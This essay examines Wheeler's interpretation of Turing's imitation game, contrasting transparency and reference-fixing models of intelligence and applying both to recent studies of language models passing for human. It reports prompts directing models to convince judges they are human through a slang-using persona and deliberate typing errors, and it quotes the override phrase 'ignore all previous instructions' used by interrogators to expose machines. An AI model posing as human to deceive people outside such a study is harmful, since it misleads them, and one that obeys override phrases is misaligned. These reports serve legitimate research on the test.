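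Turing's concession that a thinking machine might lose the game by being too unlike a person would support Wheeler better, though he doesn't use it for this purpose. Interrogators would not take this machine for a thinker, so something other than their responses must make it one. On the reference-fixing model, that could be its profile, just as chemical structure makes the odd Siberian sample water. A defender of the transparency model would have to appeal to other judges or another kind of test, and Turing specified neither. Still, Moor could accept the concession too, and it raises a difficulty for Wheeler, because a machine that thinks in a very unhuman way might not share a profile with us.

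### The expert's mistake

Turing didn't want experts about machines as judges. He plainly believed that people who ruled out machine intelligence from pride or religious feeling were wrong. Wheeler says Turing "surely" thought the same of an expert who understands a machine's program and therefore denies that the machine is intelligent. On the transparency model, all we can say against her is that her responses don't count. She is then wrong "simply because she disagrees with the domain-novice", which strikes Wheeler as uncomfortable. On the reference-fixing model, she can be wrong about something, namely the machine's computational profile.

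It is not clear that Turing thought the expert was wrong. When he wrote in 1948 that one person may see intelligence where another has found out the rules, he didn't say which of them was right. On the radio in 1952, he said that once we see the cause and effect working in the brain, we regard it as "unimaginative donkey-work", and that one might therefore be tempted to define thinking as the mental processes we don't understand. By that definition the expert is right, at least about what counts as thinking for her. Turing did not endorse the definition ("if this is right", he went on), but the remark is awkward for Wheeler, who quotes it when he introduces his argument. Turing seems to have expected that people who discovered how thinking worked would stop calling it thinking, whereas chemists still called water "water" after they discovered its structure.

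Even if the expert is mistaken, bias could explain her mistake. Gonçalves says that Turing regarded experts as biased towards explaining intelligence away. He connects this with the AI effect, the habit of deciding, once a machine can do a task, that the task never needed intelligence. A biased judge can be wrong whatever intelligence is, so her error gives no special support to the reference-fixing model.

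The transparency model also offers a better explanation than Wheeler allows. Suppose that being funny consists in amusing people who haven't heard the joke before. An editor who has analysed a joke forty times no longer laughs at it. If she said it wasn't funny, we would distrust her judgment because her work has spoiled the response that matters, not because the audience outnumbers her. Turing may have thought something similar about people who know too much about machines.

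Wheeler's account has an odd consequence for experts, who are the people best able to discover a machine's profile. On the reference-fixing model, they cannot serve as interrogators, but their later findings can overturn the interrogators' verdicts. An engineer who says "I know how this works, and it isn't thinking" could be right even if every interrogator had judged that the machine was thinking. This may be a sensible way to treat experts, but nothing in Turing's remarks about them suggests it.

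### Going behind the scenes

In the 1952 broadcast, Newman remarked that the test does not allow anyone to "go behind the scenes and criticise the method". This seems to count against Wheeler, because on the reference-fixing model, going behind the scenes is how we find out whether a verdict was correct. Wheeler doesn't return to the remark when he defends his own reading.

He could reply that Newman was explaining how to score the test, and that a rule about scoring leaves open what we may conclude later. Newman's explanation was also not very accurate, since he spoke of abiding by the scoring on "correct answers", and nobody in Turing's game scores correct answers.

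Turing criticised a machine's method at least once. In his 1951 talk "Intelligent Machinery: A Heretical Theory", he discussed a teacher who arranges a learning machine's experiences so that it automatically builds itself into a form chosen beforehand. He called this "a gross form of cheating", almost as bad as putting a man inside the machine. Gonçalves concludes that a machine qualifies for the test only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass. If so, a convincing performance was not always enough for Turing. But he was complaining about how the machine had acquired its abilities, and two machines with very different histories could end up with the same computational profile. His remark therefore weakens Newman's evidence, but it doesn't show that he thought the profile decides whether a machine is intelligent.

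### Was Turing a computationalist?

For Wheeler to be right, Turing must have thought that intelligence has an underlying nature and that this nature is computational. Many people would find this easy to believe. Jerry Fodor, who championed the computational theory of mind, traced it to Turing, and so did Searle, who attacked it. Proudfoot argues that they were wrong. Her target is a very undemanding version of the theory, which David Chalmers calls minimal computationalism. It includes the claim that the right kind of computational structure is enough for having a mind. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

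1. For Turing, thinking is an emotional concept, so whether something thinks depends partly on how observers respond to it.
2. No computational structure is therefore enough for thinking by itself.
3. If thinking is necessary for having a mind, no computational structure is enough for having a mind either.
4. So Turing was not even a minimal computationalist.

Turing did call the human brain a digital computing machine, and said he wanted to produce models of its action. Proudfoot can accept this. On her interpretation, "the brain is computational, but not the mind", because whether a computing brain thinks depends on an observer.

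As an objection to Wheeler, the argument relies on an assumption he denies. On the reference-fixing model, responses help determine what "intelligence" refers to, but having the right computational profile is enough to make something intelligent. So the step from 1 to 2 fails, and someone could hold both that intelligence is response-dependent and that minimal computationalism is true.

Proudfoot also relies on the remark about donkey-work. In the broadcast, it comes immediately after Turing imitates a listener who protests, "I wouldn't call it thinking". In her 2022 article, she takes the protest as Turing's report of how people explain away what machines can do. The donkey-work remark reads most naturally as part of the same report. If so, it isn't Turing's own theory of thinking.

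Wheeler has no better evidence. He cites no passage in which Turing says that a computational profile ultimately determines what is intelligent, and he supplies the profile himself. Turing perhaps comes closest in the 1951 broadcast, where he hoped that trying to make a thinking machine would help us find out how we think. This implies that we can discover how thinking works, but not that how it works determines what the word "thinking" applies to.

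Turing died in 1954, and Kripke and Putnam made their account of words like "water" famous only in the 1970s. Wheeler grants that reading historical figures through present-day frameworks is "always a hazardous business". Turing could have held the view without the vocabulary for it, but then we would expect him to treat the interrogator's verdict as provisional somewhere, and he doesn't in any passage that Wheeler quotes. The claim that Turing's words fit the reference-fixing model better is the weakest of the three premises, because his words are compatible with the model but give little reason to choose it over its rivals.

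### Replies to Wheeler

Wheeler's paper has drawn little direct discussion. In April 2026, Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, listed eight works that cite it. Pantsar (2025), in *Intelligence is not deception*, cites Wheeler on how to score the game and mentions his paper in a note as a further analysis of the response-dependence reading. Pantsar does not take a side, since he expressly declines to interpret what Turing ultimately meant.

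Proudfoot's 2020 paper appeared directly before Wheeler's in the same issue of *Minds and Machines*. She responds to him in a note to her 2022 article, attached to the claim that no response-independent property is enough for thinking. There she reports his objection that her interpretation assumes a particular version of response-dependence, and refers readers to a forthcoming paper, "Intelligence Naturalized, Turing-Style", for her answer. A web search for that title finds no published version.

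## What the two models say about AI systems that pass for human

Wheeler published his paper in August 2020, more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He says that fully exploring the paper's contemporary implications is beyond its scope, and he doesn't discuss any particular chatbot. Applying his two models to today's systems therefore goes beyond what he wrote.

### Chatbots in the imitation game

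Today's chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from huge quantities of it. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026; preprint 2025) had interrogators exchange messages with a human and a machine side by side for up to five minutes and then say which was the human. The players were 126 undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They played 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per game. A machine passed unless it scored significantly below 50 per cent, the score that guessing would produce.

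Some of the language models had a persona prompt telling them to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Others had a plainer prompt, which told them to convince the interrogator that they were human and gave some background about the game. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, served as a check that interrogators could spot a weak machine. The table gives the percentage of games in which interrogators chose the machine as the human.

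| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

Because five minutes is short, the researchers ran another 396 games that lasted exactly 15 minutes. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. GPT-5 scored 59 per cent and LLaMa 56 per cent with the persona prompt, while ELIZA scored 17 per cent.

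Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, got nearly the opposite result with GPT-4-Turbo. They set no time limit, and they also ran the game in which a man imitates a woman, to find out what score the computer had to match. The man fooled the interrogator in 21 of 37 games, and GPT-4-Turbo did so in one of 37. Interrogators spent an average of 24 minutes on the games with a man and a woman, and 14 on those with a computer and a human. Four of the 74 games ended within five minutes.

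Newer systems have since replaced all of these models. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) tested the later ChatGPT 5.2 in May 2026. Its 36 games were in Finnish, had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. The researchers expected the model to fail because it had presumably been trained on much less Finnish than English. Instead, 17 judges identified the human correctly, 16 chose the machine, and 3 were so unsure that the researchers counted them as undecided. The model had written its own role prompt, and the researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers.

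This is weaker evidence of a pass than it may seem. From 33 definite verdicts, it would usually be hard to tell judges who could really pick out the human 60 per cent of the time from judges who were guessing. The experiment also did not include a weak machine like ELIZA to test whether the judges could detect one.

### Which experiment meets Proudfoot's conditions?

Proudfoot's criterion requires the machine to fool an average interrogator, in open conversation, at least as often as the man does. All three experiments allowed open conversation, but only Temtsin and colleagues measured the man's score. Only they kept likely experts out of the computer's games, by excluding people from the computer science and philosophy departments. The machine failed in their experiment, which follows the criterion most closely.

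It still has flaws. More than half of the participants in the man-and-woman games studied computer or data science, so the two sets of interrogators came from rather different groups. Wheeler's version of the rule compares the same interrogator's mistakes in both games. The prompt may also have hurt the machine's performance, since it required formal language in at most two sentences but also frequent grammatical errors. Jones and Bergen doubled GPT-4.5's score by adding a persona, so GPT-4-Turbo might have done better with other instructions, though it was very far from passing.

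The passes, however, come closer to meeting the criterion than they first appear to. Jones and Bergen write that Turing suggested five minutes for the test, but Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, rightly assign that figure to his separate forecast. The 15-minute games are harder to dismiss. Temtsin and colleagues found that the man's score did not differ significantly from chance, and suggested that experimenters could save effort by using 50 per cent in its place. For a test with that pass mark, they recommend a time limit of between 14 and 23 minutes. GPT-5 and LLaMa both scored above 50 per cent in 15 minutes, so they met a simpler standard that Proudfoot and her co-authors themselves proposed.

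If the pass mark were the man's actual score of 57 per cent, GPT-5 would narrowly pass and LLaMa would narrowly fail. But he played only 37 games, so his true rate could easily be anywhere from about 40 to 70 per cent. He also played against different interrogators in another country.

Jones and Bergen didn't exclude experts either. This probably made little difference, because participants' knowledge of language models didn't consistently predict how well they did.

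### What a pass establishes

Suppose that GPT-5 with its persona has passed. On the transparency model, this establishes that it is intelligent, and nothing engineers later find inside it can change that. On the reference-fixing model, it counts as intelligent only until somebody finds that it has the wrong computational profile.

The scores are a problem for the transparency model because they vary with the interrogators. LLaMa scored 65 per cent with the Prolific participants and 45 with the undergraduates. Jones and Bergen count both as passes, since 45 is not significantly below 50. But if interrogators' mistakes make a machine intelligent, it matters which group counts as average. A defender could pool the two groups, much as we ignore small disagreements about colour, although different participants would have produced a different combined score.

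Jones and Bergen predict that results will shift as people learn what to expect from machines. On the strict transparency version, a program that passes today could therefore stop being intelligent without any change to its code. Tying intelligence to the responses of interrogators from one period would avoid this, but Turing did not specify a period. The reference-fixing model does not have this problem, because the program's profile would not have changed.

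People can also miss real differences between human and AI writing. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, showed more than 3,800 people pairs of written answers to questions about short stories, one by a human and one by a GPT model. On a scale where 0 means guessing, people asked to find GPT-5's answer scored 0.77, while those asked to find the human's answer scored 0.27, even though identifying one answer also identifies the other. When GPT-5 was the judge, it scored about 2 on both tasks. A simple statistical model that used features such as punctuation and typing errors told the two kinds of answer apart about 92 per cent of the time.

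These were single answers, not conversations, but the result distinguishes two views that are easy to confuse. A behaviourist who requires a machine to behave just as a human does would have to say that GPT-5 fell short, because its answers were measurably different. On the transparency model, the difference matters only if an average interrogator notices it.

### Human or intelligent?

Both models rely on equating "taken for human" with "taken for intelligent". Jones and Bergen's interrogators seldom looked for intelligence in the usual sense, testing knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of games. Their most common reasons for a verdict concerned a player's style of writing. One of the most reliable reasons for judging a player human was that the player didn't know something any AI should know. Some interrogators took ELIZA for a person because it seemed sarcastic or rude. Jones and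 Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness, and Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the persona-prompted models won by making the kinds of mistakes a person would.

On the transparency model, the interrogators' reasons don't matter, because only the score counts. They do matter on the reference-fixing model, which takes "intelligence" to refer to whatever accounts for the interrogators' responses. If slang and typing errors account for them, the responses may pick out something other than intelligence, as if people had learned to identify water by the shape of the bottle.

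Jones and Bergen reply that superficial tricks can't fully explain a machine's success, because to pass it has to seem more human than a real person about half the time. That seems right. Slang can decide the result only when both players can keep up a sensible conversation. ELIZA can't, and it does badly even though some people like its rudeness. So a high score is evidence of real conversational ability. A low score is much harder to interpret, since GPT-4o scored slightly lower than ELIZA despite being far more capable.

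### What a failure establishes

Temtsin and colleagues conclude that recent claims for language models are unsupported. Their experiment does rule out the argument that GPT-4-Turbo thinks because it passes the test. But the model's 36 defeats don't show that it can't think, because Proudfoot's criterion allows that a thinking machine may fail.

The strict transparency version implies that a computer that fails the test is not intelligent. GPT-4.5 passed with its persona but failed without it, at least with the undergraduates. It would follow that a few lines in the prompt about slang and shyness made an unintelligent machine intelligent.

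Proudfoot can avoid this problem because she writes that a *capacity* to appear intelligent is sufficient. One could say that GPT-4.5 already had the capacity and that the prompt supplied instructions for using it. Bergen similarly says in the UC San Diego article that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what appearing human requires. (ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own prompt, so this may already be less true.) But then a model that fails with one prompt might still have passed with another.

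The reference-fixing model most naturally implies that GPT-4.5 is equally intelligent with either prompt. The prompt does not alter the trained network, so if the network has the right profile when it passes, it presumably has it when it fails. When it fails, it would then resemble the Siberian sample that is water but does not seem to be. Someone could object that the profile consists in the computations the network carries out, which change with the prompt. Wheeler does not describe profiles in enough detail to decide between these answers.

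### Looking inside

An investigator would need a description of the profile that underlies intelligence to confirm a provisional verdict. She would then have to show that human beings have that profile and find a way to detect it in a trained network. There is no agreed description, so this work can't properly begin.

Whether language models count as intelligent depends on which of Wheeler's example profiles intelligence requires. A language model is a network of simple connected units that learns largely by predicting text. If intelligence requires the rule-governed handling of symbols, language models seem to lack it, unless the network follows such rules at some higher level of description. If being such a network is enough, they have it, but so does a program that filters spam. If intelligence belongs to systems that constantly predict their own inputs, someone has to decide whether predicting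 the next word of a text is the right sort of prediction.

People may be able to withdraw a verdict without a complete profile. They could tell fool's gold from gold by its weight long before they knew about atomic numbers. Similarly, an engineer who discovered that a chatbot was copying its side of every conversation from stored transcripts would have good reason to stop calling it intelligent.

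Most discoveries would be less clear-cut. Jones and Bergen found that questions about human experiences were among the least effective at exposing the machines. They suggest that models can easily imitate answers to such questions because their training text contains many descriptions of things like the feeling of wind on one's face. A chatbot does not arrive at its description of this feeling as a person would. That could count against its intelligence, or it could show only that the chatbot is pretending, as the game requires. Choosing between these conclusions would require knowing which differences from human beings matter.

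Investigators also can't find out what a machine judge bases its verdicts on just by asking it. When Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5 explain its verdicts as a judge, its explanations only partly matched the features of the text that predicted those verdicts. Human judges were worse at the task but comparatively better at reporting what they had based their verdicts on.

### Dennett's alternative

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional systems theory would make the search for a profile unnecessary. On this theory, we use the "intentional strategy" when we attribute beliefs and desires to a thing and predict that it will act sensibly on them. We do this with a chess computer when we expect it to save its queen because it wants to win. In a passage Wheeler quotes, Dennett writes that "all there is" to having beliefs is behaving in ways that this strategy can "reliably" predict.

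Wheeler finds it tempting to read this theory as a response-dependent view of mind, since what counts as a believer would depend partly on whether people find it predictable when they treat it as one. He does not say which of his models the theory fits. The phrase "all there is" sounds like the transparency model. Taken literally, it would mean that a machine with stored answers has beliefs as long as the strategy works on it. But people's responses may not be essential, since a system could be predictable in this way even if nobody ever tried to predict it.

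Dennett's standard also differs from Turing's in that the observer doesn't have to be fooled. She may know that she is dealing with a machine. She can even be an expert, because someone who understands a chess program may still find its next move easier to predict from its goals than from its code.

A chatbot can therefore do well by one standard and badly by the other. GPT-4-Turbo lost nearly every game, but a user who asks it to shorten a letter can predict roughly what it will do by supposing that it understands the request and wants to help. This strategy works less well in some of Jones and Bergen's games. Their most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or commands such as "ignore all previous instructions", though Jones and Bergen caution that the interrogators who tried such things may simply have been more skilful. A player who wanted to win would not obey that command, so anyone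 who attributes this desire to a machine that obeys will predict the wrong reply. People are inconsistent too, and the word "reliably" does not specify how many wrong predictions are too many.

The persona raises another problem because the beliefs and desires that best predict GPT-4.5's replies may be those of a shy young person who doesn't exist. Anyone applying Dennett's theory would have to decide whether those beliefs and desires belong to the machine or to the character it is playing.
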